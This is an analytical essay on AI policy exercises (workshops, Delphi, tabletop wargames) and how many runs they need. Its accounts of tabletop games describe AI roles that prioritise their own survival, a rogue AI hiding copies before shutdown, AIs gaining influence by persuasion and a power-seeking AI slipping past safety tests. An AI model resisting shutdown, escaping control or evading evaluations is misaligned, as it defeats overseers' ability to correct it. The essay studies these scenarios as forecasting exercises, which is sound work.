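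Threshold 2030 also collected individual forecasts. In their writing about the most advanced scenario, in which AI outperforms people at all cognitive work, participants described unemployment as high as 40%. Their own forecasts for 2030, made without assuming any of the scenarios, were a 2% rise in global unemployment, 9% fewer programmers and 6% more physicians. These answers are consistent, because someone can believe that such an AI would destroy many jobs and also doubt that it will arrive or spread by 2030. Without the forecasts, readers could have mistaken the 40% for a prediction.

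### Leading the discussion

Next, the facilitator has to draw out what each person knows. This is hard because groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full information, and when every member had read all of it, 83% of the groups chose him. In other groups, the researchers divided all the information among the members so that each saw only some of his strengths, and only 18% of these groups chose him.

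Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod confirmed the effect in 2012, when they combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. Information is also divided in most AI policy workshops, since organisers invite people because they know different things. For example, the developer's engineer might know that a proper test takes three weeks, while an official knows that the regulator has only two people who could repeat it. Thirty days may look sufficient to both until they put these facts together.

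A facilitator should put specific questions to particular people rather than ask "What does everyone think?" For example, they could ask the official how many people could check the test, and then ask the engineer how long two people would need. Going round the table and letting senior people speak last also helps prevent silence and deference. The facilitator should not share their own opinion, since participants may treat it as the expected answer.

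Time is a serious constraint. The nuclear workshop's 18 questions began with a one-sentence description of the scenario, went on to risks, safeguards and unintended consequences, and ended with the biggest questions for research. If four groups of 15 had each spent six hours on them, they would have had 20 minutes per question, or 80 seconds per person. A facilitator with that schedule has to choose between covering every question and following up a good answer.

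### Probing disagreement

When a group agrees early, a facilitator can ask someone to argue the other side. On its second day, Threshold 2030 divided everyone into two teams to debate whether labour's share of GDP, the part of national income that goes to workers, would rise or fall by 2030. One team argued that AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive. The other pointed to call centres and content creation, where AI was already replacing people. Participants converged on a fairly stable share, mainly because they expected slow adoption and knew that the share had changed little during earlier technological revolutions. Group pressure probably doesn't explain this, because participants had also predicted a stable share in their individual forecasts the day before.

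If people still disagree, the facilitator should find out why. Two people who want different waiting periods may expect different results from the same test, or they may expect the same results but disagree about how bad a delay would be. More evidence could settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

The Delphi method is a more formal remedy for conformity and dominance. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For the thirty-day rule, each expert might estimate how many days a regulator needs to check a dangerous capability. Someone who answered 90 days could explain that the regulator must first get secure access to the model, and the others could revise their estimates without knowing whether a minister or a student had made the point.

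Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND described an early trial of Delphi in 1963. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by three quarters. Over five questionnaires, the range of estimates narrowed from between 50 and 5,000 to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the trial showed that the experts moved closer to agreement but not whether they were accurate. Experiments on questions with known answers provide better evidence. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they were less accurate, and two ties. That is only eight studies, and many experiments on Delphi used students rather than experts.

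Delphi also makes it harder to ask follow-up questions and usually takes longer than a conversation, so organisers often borrow only parts of it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, combined what it called "Delphi-inspired" expert groups with other methods to write AI scenarios, and warned that its approach was not universally replicable. In a one-day workshop, a facilitator could hold an anonymous vote before and after the discussion and ask for the reasons behind any change.

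### Recording and writing up

A notetaker should record reasons, dissent and changes of mind as well as conclusions, or the report will make the group look more united than it was. The Ottawa report has an appendix on the separate discussions, which records some specific views. The group that considered a stall in AI progress concluded that wider use of existing systems would transform national security even without better models. The group that considered a single ASI under American control thought a rival might start a nuclear war before the gap in power became too large. Its members added that governments would react to an apparent ASI, whether or not it was real.

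This group also had an important disagreement about how much an ASI could solve. Some members thought it could solve nearly every problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will rather than good ideas. Including both positions in the report is useful, but readers can't tell how many people held each. The appendix mostly uses phrases such as "some participants" and "several contributors", and with about 30 people at the whole workshop, "several" could mean three.

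In other places, the reasoning is missing. The list of risks from company-controlled ASIs includes people's one-sided emotional relationships with AI systems, but the summary of that discussion leaves out who worried about this and why it would threaten national security. The Chatham House Rule makes such gaps harder to fill because it forbids naming a speaker's employer. A report can still give the number of participants for and against a proposal without identifying anyone.

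The write-up can also mix the participants' views with the organisers'. Cass-Beggs and da Mota invited participants to comment on a draft, which was a sensible check against misreporting. But their executive summary draws on both the workshop and the background literature, so readers have to turn to the appendix to see what the groups discussed. After its July 2026 workshop, the Partnership on AI published a readout and planned two further reports, one to develop the scenarios and one to develop the most promising proposals through more consultations, according to its *Planning for More Than One Future*. Separate documents should make it easier to distinguish participants' proposals from the organisers' later additions.

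### When participants take roles

A workshop is more like a game when participants play roles instead of speaking for themselves. At a symposium in Washington in April 2025, participants played the Chinese government and American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the crisis they faced, which began with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, along with weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. The teams had to judge uncertain information, coordinate and respond in real time.

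The institute concluded that existing methods of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI crises. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was no plan or manual for any of these events. His remark is good evidence that people in the room didn't know of a plan, but a government could have a secret one. The institute's account doesn't give the number of participants. It also doesn't explain how the results of the teams' actions were decided, so it is hard to tell whether the teams faced the consequences of their choices or mainly discussed each new piece of news.

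The AI Futures Project's exercise is better documented. It grew out of the group's work on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. They are supposed to act as these parties realistically would, given what each party knows and wants.

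A session lasts three to four hours. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the story, so even eight three-month turns would cover only two years. Early free-form games of Intelligence Rising could cover that much in one turn. Covering less time in each turn leaves more room for details such as how long a government takes to notice a problem, whom it consults and what the company does in the meantime.

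The facilitator, called "Reality", plays every role not taken by a player and decides what happens when actions conflict. If the result is uncertain, the facilitator rolls dice. For example, if the Chinese team tries to steal the company's model, the facilitator might judge that the theft has a 40% chance of success and roll a ten-sided die, with one to four meaning success. Rolling the die prevents the facilitator from choosing the more interesting outcome, but the 40% is still a personal judgement. The facilitator therefore needs to know a great deal about AI, security and politics. Intelligence Rising had the same difficulty, and CSER notes that fixed rules later reduced the expertise its facilitators needed.

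In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes a session with about a dozen people in which he played the AI. One player was the US president, another was the president's chief of staff, and a third represented the entire AI safety community. A dice roll at the start determined the AI's values. It would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose, but it wasn't evil. The other players' choices could change much of the story, but AI progress followed the pace of *AI 2027*.

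Adler played an AI that soon became more intelligent than any person, and he thought a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. If the human players defeat such an AI, they may have shown only that they can beat the person playing it. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans work unusually well, but then the outcome depends on the facilitator's opinion of superintelligence.

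*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* includes another participant's account of a session in Washington. The AI openly went rogue, and governments agreed to shut it down and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. When the players assessed their position at the end, they largely agreed they had lost.

The delay is the more useful part of this story because it gives officials a specific problem to work on, which is how to find copies that an AI made before the shutdown. The defeat is weaker evidence because the players never played it out. They only predicted, in a closing discussion, that the AI would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone. The room included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures, so others may have hesitated to disagree. A written vote before the discussion would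 have been an easy precaution.

The exercise and the forecast have also influenced each other. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, and its timeline then set the pace of AI progress in Adler's session. If later sessions resemble the forecast, some of the resemblance comes from this shared history. These sessions can still reveal reactions the forecasters hadn't thought of, but they don't independently confirm that events would unfold that way.

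## What does each method assume about the actors?

Anyone who designs or runs an exercise has to decide how companies and governments behave, at least where no player does. One example is the rival that launches on day 10 of the thirty-day wait. A script that fixes the launch assumes that the rival won't hold back. If the rules let a team decide whether to launch, a harsh penalty for the developer that waits can still make waiting look foolish. In a workshop, the assumption may become apparent only when someone says that a rival would obviously launch and nobody disagrees.

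Assumptions about the actors cover six things: who gets a role, what each actor wants, what it knows, which options it has, what its moves lead to and who plays it. They matter because a result may simply repeat what the organisers assumed.

### Roles and goals

In Robot Insurgency, every participant sits on the same American cabinet committee. Nobody plays the companies that make the robots or the AI developers whose staff could analyse the hostile agents. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted help from both. Because nobody played these companies, the committee couldn't find out whether they would agree or what they would want in return.

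Intelligence Rising gives a bigger part to companies, but only to large ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that by 2024 small start-ups were leading in developing the most innovative AI. In the game, start-ups appear only as sudden shocks and have no lasting role. Firms that promote open-weight models, such as Mistral and Meta, were also hard to model. The designers included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last.

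Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend the short list of actors with evidence from the early free-form games, in which they tried out other teams. Teams with no advanced AI research and no direct power to govern it could do little and rarely changed the outcome. But the facilitator decided what every team's actions led to, so a facilitator who already believed that small actors don't matter would have produced the same result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warn that powerful actors can increase risk by open-sourcing advanced technology. The warning may be right, but games without a team for an open-weight developer offer little support for it.

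The rules also set each team's goals through victory conditions, which states can pursue by building up soft, hard or cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that espionage was widespread and that most teams broke promises in secret while criticising others in public. They also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one team's gain is another's loss. Hacking a rival is good play in such a game, so it is weak evidence of what a real government would do.

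No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. This finding about goals is harder to dismiss, but the rules may have contributed to it. Teams often reached that technology on the final turn, when waiting would have meant never using it. The designers could test this by letting the game run for two turns after the first deployment and seeing whether any team waits.

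In a workshop, participants usually speak for themselves, so nobody assigns them goals. This avoids artificial victory conditions, but a developer's employee may describe the goals that the company would like its regulator to think it has. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, dice determine the AI's goals, as they did in the session that Adler played. This is sensible because nobody knows what a future AI will want, but the organisers still choose the possible goals and the odds of each.

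### Information and options

Smith and colleagues set Robot Insurgency close to the present because AI was improving so quickly. This also means participants don't have to guess who will be in power in 2035. But it gives the attacker a very advanced AI while the government has today's tools. In every run, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences. A country where such advanced AI existed might already have some of these defences, so the exercise may make the government look more helpless than it would be.

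The designers of Intelligence Rising instead made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted players to consider that it might outrun their expectations. Fast progress also kept world politics familiar for the whole game. By 2024 the designers had concluded, to their "chagrin", that the faster pace was more accurate. But it also left the government teams less time to respond, which helped produce the finding that governments fall behind.

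The options that players see can influence them as much as the facts. Robot Insurgency gives players papers with prepared courses of action, which is realistic because real staff write such papers too. But the published report doesn't reproduce them, so readers who wonder why a group discussed military action can't check how prominently the papers suggested it or what milder options they included.

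Intelligence Rising lets players propose anything, but its facilitators can still draw their attention to a particular choice. After teams sign a treaty to slow AI development, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply or cheat, and indicate how easily it could cheat under the agreed inspections. Usually at least one team with substantial AI resources cheats. Some of these teams would no doubt have thought of cheating themselves, but others may have got the idea from the question. Comparing these games with ones in which the facilitator doesn't ask would help to distinguish the two groups.

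### Consequences

If the American team in Intelligence Rising tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator may require the team to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that full nationalisation is easier in China. This is probably true, but the games can't confirm it, since the facilitators had made nationalisation harder for the American team.

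Open-ended actions leave even more to the facilitator. In one online game, which its facilitator and players later described, the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent agreed to stop most research into more capable AI. The American players expected the agreement to freeze progress, but the facilitator then told them that companies outside the four teams would continue their research. Later Alphabet broke the agreement, and the facilitator told the Chinese player that other countries would condone a military response. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons.

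Each ruling was defensible, but with different rulings the agreement might have held and the attack might not have happened. The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have kept its research secret and that dice should have decided whether it did, but that the move had come as a surprise. This admission is very useful for judging the result, and most reports on exercises contain nothing like it.

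### Players and facilitators

Players of Intelligence Rising were mostly from Europe and the United States, and many were much more comfortable playing Western actors than the Chinese government or a Chinese company. Of the 43 games, 34 were in Europe or the United States, one was in Singapore, and eight were fully remote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they don't know whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate.

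This weakens several of their findings about China. They report that the Chinese government usually acted rationally and consistently to reduce catastrophic risk, and that the government and the Chinese company behaved almost as one team. Nobody told the two teams to work together, so their cooperation reflects what mostly Western players believe about relations between the Chinese state and Chinese companies. A group of Chinese officials and engineers might play the same roles with much more conflict.

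Players had similar difficulty portraying American presidents. The game holds an election every two turns, and even American players struggled to switch from a president of one party to one of the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements severely and tended to end badly for the world. Portrayals of the new president varied a lot, which the researchers took as a sign of how uncertain a real transition would be. But portrayals would also vary if the players didn't know how a Republican administration works. Former officials from such an administration could help settle which explanation is better.

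Similarly, an American player in the online game could not say afterwards whether the team had modelled a likely administration or an altruist in government. That team had led the effort for the safety agreement, so the agreement may be better evidence about the player than about the United States.

The facilitators also brought their own assumptions. The same three people designed Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games and wrote up the results. They were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and facilitators recruited new colleagues through their professional networks. They acknowledge pushing stories in particular directions, knowingly and unknowingly. Some clients paid for their games and the facilitators received a fixed fee, but roughly half of the games were unpaid, so money is probably not the main concern.

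A bigger concern is that Intelligence Rising is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A facilitator who shares this aim has a reason to let a neglected danger cause some harm in the game, even when acting in good faith. The three also report that running the games made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. Because they helped write the rules and decided many of the outcomes, their change of mind isn't independent evidence of the danger. They deserve credit for disclosing all this and for asking other teams to develop and run their own games.

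The table covers the same six points for each method. "Outsider" means someone who wasn't in the room and has only what the organisers publish.

| Assumption | Scripted exercise | Rule-based wargame | Facilitated workshop or free-form role-play | Can an outsider find and dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a role | Script | Rulebook | Organisers' guest list or list of roles | Usually, though a missing role is easy to overlook |
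| What each actor wants | Script for absent actors; players for their own roles | Rulebook, through victory conditions | Participants themselves; sometimes a role sheet or dice | Yes for published rules; rarely for a participant's private motives |
| What it knows | Script | Rulebook for secrets; facilitator for the rest | Briefing paper, then the facilitator's answers | Yes for a published briefing; seldom for spoken answers |
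| Which options it has | Script, through prepared courses of action | Rulebook for research; players and facilitator for open-ended actions | Facilitator's questions and participants' ideas | Only if the organisers publish the options and questions |
| What its moves lead to | Script, which fixes the next event | Rulebook for dice and resources; facilitator for open-ended actions | Facilitator's rulings in a role-play; the group's opinion in a workshop | Yes for fixed events and dice rules; rulings need a written record |
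| Who plays it | Organisers' invitations | Organisers' or client's invitations | Organisers' invitations | Partly, since reports give professions more often than names |

### "Plan A" and "Optimal China"

A participant played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise and described both, which gives an unusual chance to see one set of assumptions change. The first version was similar to "Plan A", the group's proposal for avoiding disaster. In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario built around this plan, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

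In the Plan A run, the US government was much more competent, and much more worried about AI, than the participant expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was competent and worried instead. It considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

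The participant attributed the difference to what each government could offer. If the talks in Plan A had failed, the United States would probably have won the AI race, though with some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. It made a counterproposal, but couldn't win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, the United States was ahead in computing power and cared little about an AI takeover. Even if China did better safety work and put everything into catching up, it would still have nothing the Americans wanted. The story also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time.

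One run of each version is enough to suggest this explanation and justify investigating it. The explanation suggests that a cautious government also needs leverage. An analyst can examine that claim without playing again, by asking how far ahead the United States is in computing power and which countries depend on it too heavily to support a Chinese proposal. The second run also drew attention to a specific weakness in safety testing. American developers missed the problem because they tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, and the AI, which sought power but had some ethical limits, would never have behaved that way.

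The two runs can't show that Plan A works or that a Chinese-led pause would fail, partly because the results could be due to chance. If humans won half of all runs whichever government was cautious, there would still be a one in four chance (0.5 × 0.5) that they would win a single run of Plan A and lose a single run of Optimal China. Dice also determine whether the AI shares human aims, doesn't share them, or has a mixture of goals, so an unlucky roll could have made the second run harder before anybody moved.

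The two runs also differed in more than one assumption. In the second, the US government was no longer cautious, while the Chinese government was more cautious and refused to accept American dominance. A run in which neither government is especially cautious would help to separate the effects of these changes. If the AIs won that run as well, American caution would seem decisive and Chinese caution irrelevant. If the humans won, the players would have to ask whether China's attempt to stop the United States had made things worse.

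Play and adjudication also mattered. Another person in the second game thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively. In the first game, Brazil turned China down, but the participant doesn't list Brazil among the roles. The facilitator may well have decided Brazil's answer, since the facilitator plays the rest of the world in the version that the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised. The AIs also gained influence early by persuading people, and the participant doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive.

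The AI Futures Project has an interest in the first result because it recommends the plan that succeeded. Its facilitators could be fair and still find a pause more believable than a sceptic would. A team that doubts pause agreements could run the same scenario and decide for itself how hard it would be to verify that nobody was secretly training a new model.

An outsider disputed one of the game's assumptions after reading a participant's account. The reader expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, even if they ran on the same model, because each would follow the instructions of whoever deployed it. The game seemed to have only a handful. Someone who had played replied that computing power was very unevenly distributed, and that the five largest groups of AIs held roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The two could then use evidence to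 argue about how concentrated computing power is likely to be, but only because a participant had chosen to write about the game.

### Written scripts or expert correction?

One argument for scripts over discussions is that they make the organisers' assumptions easier to challenge. If the organisers assume that a rival would launch on day 10, they must write that into the script, and a critic can object that the rival would have waited. A facilitator who believes the same thing can steer a discussion towards it without writing it down.

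Intelligence Rising provides some support for this. Its designers drew up their chart of AI advances in 2020, compared it with what had happened by 2024, and judged that it had held up surprisingly well. They were assessing their own work, but anyone with the chart could repeat the comparison, which would not be possible with a facilitator's impression during a 2020 discussion that progress "felt about right".

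Fixed rules also make errors easier for critics to spot, because a wrong rule causes the same error in every game, rather than one that changes with the facilitator.

However, a written assumption helps critics only if they can read it. When people online asked for the full rules of Intelligence Rising, a member of the team replied that many were still under development and that only the developers knew them. Robot Insurgency's report summarises the story but omits the intelligence reports and the experts' briefings. A script also doesn't show what its writers never considered. Intelligence Rising gave start-ups a marginal role, but nothing in its rulebook marks this as an error, so a reader has to know the industry to notice it.

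Those who prefer workshops can reply that experts catch mistakes that a script would leave in place. If the scenario has the regulator repeating the developer's tests in a week, an official taking part can explain that the regulator doesn't have the staff. A workshop can then continue with a more realistic estimate, while in a scripted exercise the next inject may still be written as if the tests were complete.

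Players have corrected game designers. After one participant in Intelligence Rising asked for a better way to represent computing power, the designers added one. The gap mattered because players competed over computing power in most games. In about a third of the recent games, computing power was China's main reason for acting against Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

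But experts can correct only what they know, so discussion will not fix an error that everybody in the room shares. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, and players still found the Chinese roles hard. The facilitator must also be willing to accept a correction. Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this resistance among common misconceptions, although they concede that the players may have judged the market realistically.

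If an official at a workshop changes the group's mind about the regulator's staff and the report gives only the final recommendation, outsiders can't check whether the official was right. The case for either scripts or expert correction is therefore stronger when outsiders can check the assumptions, which requires a published script or a record of each correction and the reason for it.

Organisers can get both advantages by keeping a script fixed during a run, collecting the participants' objections and revising the script before the next series. RAND did something similar when it made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, but its report doesn't list them. A list of the changes, with reasons, would let readers judge both the original assumptions and the corrections.

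### Remedies

Publishing the script is the easiest remedy, and it should include the briefings, the options and any odds the facilitator used. Organisers often have good reason to wait until after the game, since players who know a leak is coming on day 20 will prepare for it. The French cybersecurity agency hid its script from players during the exercise and released the materials afterwards. For a game with open-ended actions, a log of rulings is just as important. An entry could be as short as "Congress passes the rule but exempts existing products; I thought the companies' lobbying would win them something."

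Rotating facilitators helps only if they think differently, and the three who ran Intelligence Rising were too alike. Comparing a lawyer who has worked in Congress with an engineer from a start-up would be a better test. Without running a whole game, each could read the same orders from an old one and write down how likely the thirty-day rule would be to pass. If one says 70% and the other 20%, any conclusion that depends on the rule passing is much less secure.

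Current and former officials can reduce the guesswork about how their offices would act. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups included current or former senior officials in roles they had direct experience of. They know whom a secretary would call first and which proposals would fail legal review. They are also busy, and they may protect their department's reputation. An American official has no special insight into how a Chinese minister would respond, and organisers in Washington are unlikely to be able to invite the minister. Chinese scholars or former diplomats who have negotiated with Beijing would be more realistic choices for that role.

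The most informative remedy is to vary one assumption at a time. For Plan A and Optimal China, organisers could keep the same facilitator, start date and AI goals, and change only how cautious the US government is. RAND has proposed comparisons of this kind, in which some groups could trace the attack quickly. With two settings for each of the six assumptions in the table, an organiser needs only seven versions to try a baseline and each change on its own, compared with 64 to try every combination.

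The short list can miss the effects of assumptions that matter only together. For example, a cautious China may achieve nothing if the United States is reckless but a great deal if the United States is cautious too, and only a version in which both are cautious could reveal this.

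## How many runs does each method allow, and what can they show?

Testing a baseline and then changing six assumptions one at a time takes at least seven runs, and more if the organisers want to rule out luck. Few AI exercises have been run that many times with the same design.

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played over almost four years, about 11 a year, with nearly 200 hours of play. Facilitators filled in the standard form for only 17 games, so much of the evidence about the other 26 comes from their memory.

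RAND's two-hour exercises accumulate runs faster. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs over the past year and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. But these runs covered nine scenarios, so each had fewer than six on average. The Robot Insurgency scenario had four. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a crisis in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company claims to have it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. A later, undated RAND page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, mentions "hundreds" of simulations but gives no figure for any one scenario.

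Organisers usually hold a facilitated workshop once and write it up. Splitting the participants into groups doesn't add runs if each group discusses a different scenario, as the groups in Ottawa did.

### What limits replays

Experts have little time, which limits how often these exercises can be run. RAND designed its exercises for at least ten players and scheduled them only when it was confident of getting ten people with varied backgrounds. Larger games are much harder to repeat. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a full-scale wargame can last more than a week, take over a year to plan and need a team of adjudicators and notetakers. A decision game is much quicker to run and works online with little loss in data quality.

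A script also works only once for each player. Robot Insurgency depends on the committee not knowing who launched the attack, so nobody who has played it or read RAND's report can play it properly. Publishing a script lets critics examine its assumptions, but it makes new players harder to find. People can replay a rule-based game because their moves produce different events each time, but they will have learned which strategies win, so their second game isn't the same test as their first.

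Scenarios also go out of date. The attack in Robot Insurgency takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, a period that has now passed. RAND can easily change the date, but a group playing in 2027 will have different ideas about what AI can do from a group that played in 2025. In Intelligence Rising, early turns tended to centre on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games played before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Players in later years also knew more about AI risk. Differences between early and late games may therefore have nothing to do with the rules.

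Organisers can avoid much of this by having many groups play at the same time. The French cybersecurity agency ran one hidden script with 200 players at its Paris exercise. With ten players to a table, that would give 20 runs in an afternoon, before anybody could leak the plot. But the agency published only combined answers, so readers can't compare the tables.

### What a few runs can miss

Suppose one group in five would respond to a crisis by asking a rival company for help. In four independent runs, each with a different group, the chance that no group does this is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In 43 runs, it is less than 0.01%. In general, the chance that a response with probability *p* never appears in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

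The same formula gives an upper limit on how common a response could be when no run produced it. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* for which the chance of never seeing the response in *n* runs is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 53% for four runs and 7% for 43. After four runs without a response, more than half of similar groups might still give it.

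| Exercise | Runs | Chance of never seeing a response that one group in five would give | 95% upper limit on a response that nobody gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workshop held once | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 41% | 53% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 26% | 39% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 11% | 26% |
| Intelligence Rising, games with a standard form | 17 | 2% | 16% |
| Intelligence Rising, all games | 43 | under 0.01% | 7% |

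Unanimous results need the same caution. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China. Even if only 47% of such groups would want one, all four would still want one about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Only one of the four groups pointed out that the government's own communications would probably be compromised. The 95% interval for one in four extends from below 1% to about 81%, so four groups are too few to estimate with any precision how common the worry is.

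The finding that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI for safety reasons looks much stronger with 43 games. If the games were independent and facilitators offered the choice to delay in all of them, at most about 7% of similar teams would delay. Facilitators offered it in almost all games, so the limit is slightly higher. If only the 17 games with a standard form were reliably recorded, the limit rises to 16%.

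The games weren't fully independent either. The same three people ran them and exchanged lessons, and word of mouth brought in many groups that already cared about AI risk. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on such risks. The 7% limit therefore applies to teams like these under these rules, and not to real companies, which would not be making their decisions on the last turn of a game.

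### Comparing two versions

Many policy questions call for a comparison. Suppose 30% of groups would pause a release under one version of a rule and 60% under another. Even with a difference this large, a few runs of each version could easily show little or no difference, or even more pauses under the first version.

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. This means they would detect the difference in 80% of experiments if it exists, and would report one in 5% of experiments if it doesn't. The number of runs for each version is then:

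*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, the 0.84 to the 80% power, and 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance, first if the two versions have the same effect and then if they differ. The formula gives (1.379 + 0.563)² ÷ 0.09 = 41.9, so the researchers need 42 runs of each version, or 84 in all.

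Doing 84 runs at the pace of Intelligence Rising would take more than seven years. RAND could do them in about 19 months at its 2025 pace if it ran nothing else, but at 12 players per run it would need about 1,000 people who hadn't heard the story. Detecting smaller effects would take far more runs. Telling 30% from 40% would take 356 runs of each version.

Very large effects need fewer runs. If four groups play each version, and every group pauses under one rule while none does under the other, the difference is significant at the 5% level after only eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight groups pause, and only two of them separate the versions perfectly, so chance alone would produce this result about 3% of the time. A small series can therefore detect a rule that changes every group's behaviour, but few rules are likely to do that.

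Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends, and eventually judge which policies are best, once a scenario has had a "sufficiently large number of runs". They don't say how many that is. Comparisons like the one above would need several times as many runs as the ten of Viral Uplift.

### More players or more runs?

The number of runs is a better measure of sample size than the number of players. Players in the same group hear each other's arguments, follow the same confident speaker and react to the same facilitator, so their answers tend to be similar. Four groups of 12 therefore provide less evidence than a survey of 48 people who answer independently.

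Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-group correlation, which is 0 when people in the same group answer no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 when everyone in a group gives the same answer. For groups of *m* players with correlation *r*, the effective number of players is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 12 players per group and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 48 players carry as much information as about 11 independent people.

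Making the groups larger adds little information. With the same correlation, four groups of 1,000 players would together count as only about 13 independent players. Adding a fifth group of 12 would help more than adding hundreds of people to the first four.

Organisers can get more data from the same players by collecting private answers before anyone speaks, as Threshold 2030 did. Those answers are closer to independent, but they measure what individuals think. Studying what a cabinet or a company's leadership would decide after discussing a crisis requires group decisions, and each run produces only one.

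### Games with hundreds of runs

Route Fifty's *Can data-rich war games improve decisions?* (2019) quotes Andrew Reddie, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, as saying that discussion-based exercises had led to a "theory-rich, but data-poor environment". *Next-generation wargames*, a 2018 article in *Science* by Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues, had proposed applying experimental principles to wargames. In such a game, researchers randomly assign players to different versions, keep everything else the same and record every move.

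Their own game, SIGNAL, produced the larger of two notable datasets. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) asked whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as bombs with a small blast, make nuclear war more likely. One theory is that leaders would be more willing to use them, while another is that they deter attacks because an enemy would find the threat to use them more believable.

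In each game, three players with fictional countries on an online map competed for territory, resources and infrastructure over five rounds. Two of the countries had nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all high-yield weapons, and in 216 games the two countries also had tailored weapons. Fixed rules decided every result, so the games needed no facilitator, and 1,275 people could play through a web browser.

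The tailored weapons made almost no difference in Reddie and Goldblum's estimates, which imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions. Because of chance, the true rate with tailored weapons could be roughly 8 percentage points lower or 9 points higher. Players might also have fired in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Without that round, the rates were 61% and 66%, a gap that chance can easily explain.

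Reddie and Goldblum got a different answer from a survey, in which they put similar crises to 208 people and asked what they would advise. About 33% of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64% of those who also had tailored ones. This difference is almost the same as in the example above, and the sample was large enough to detect it. But respondents could choose as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from, which may have caused part of the difference. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people who ranked nuclear use first, the rates were about 9% and 15%, a gap that chance could explain.

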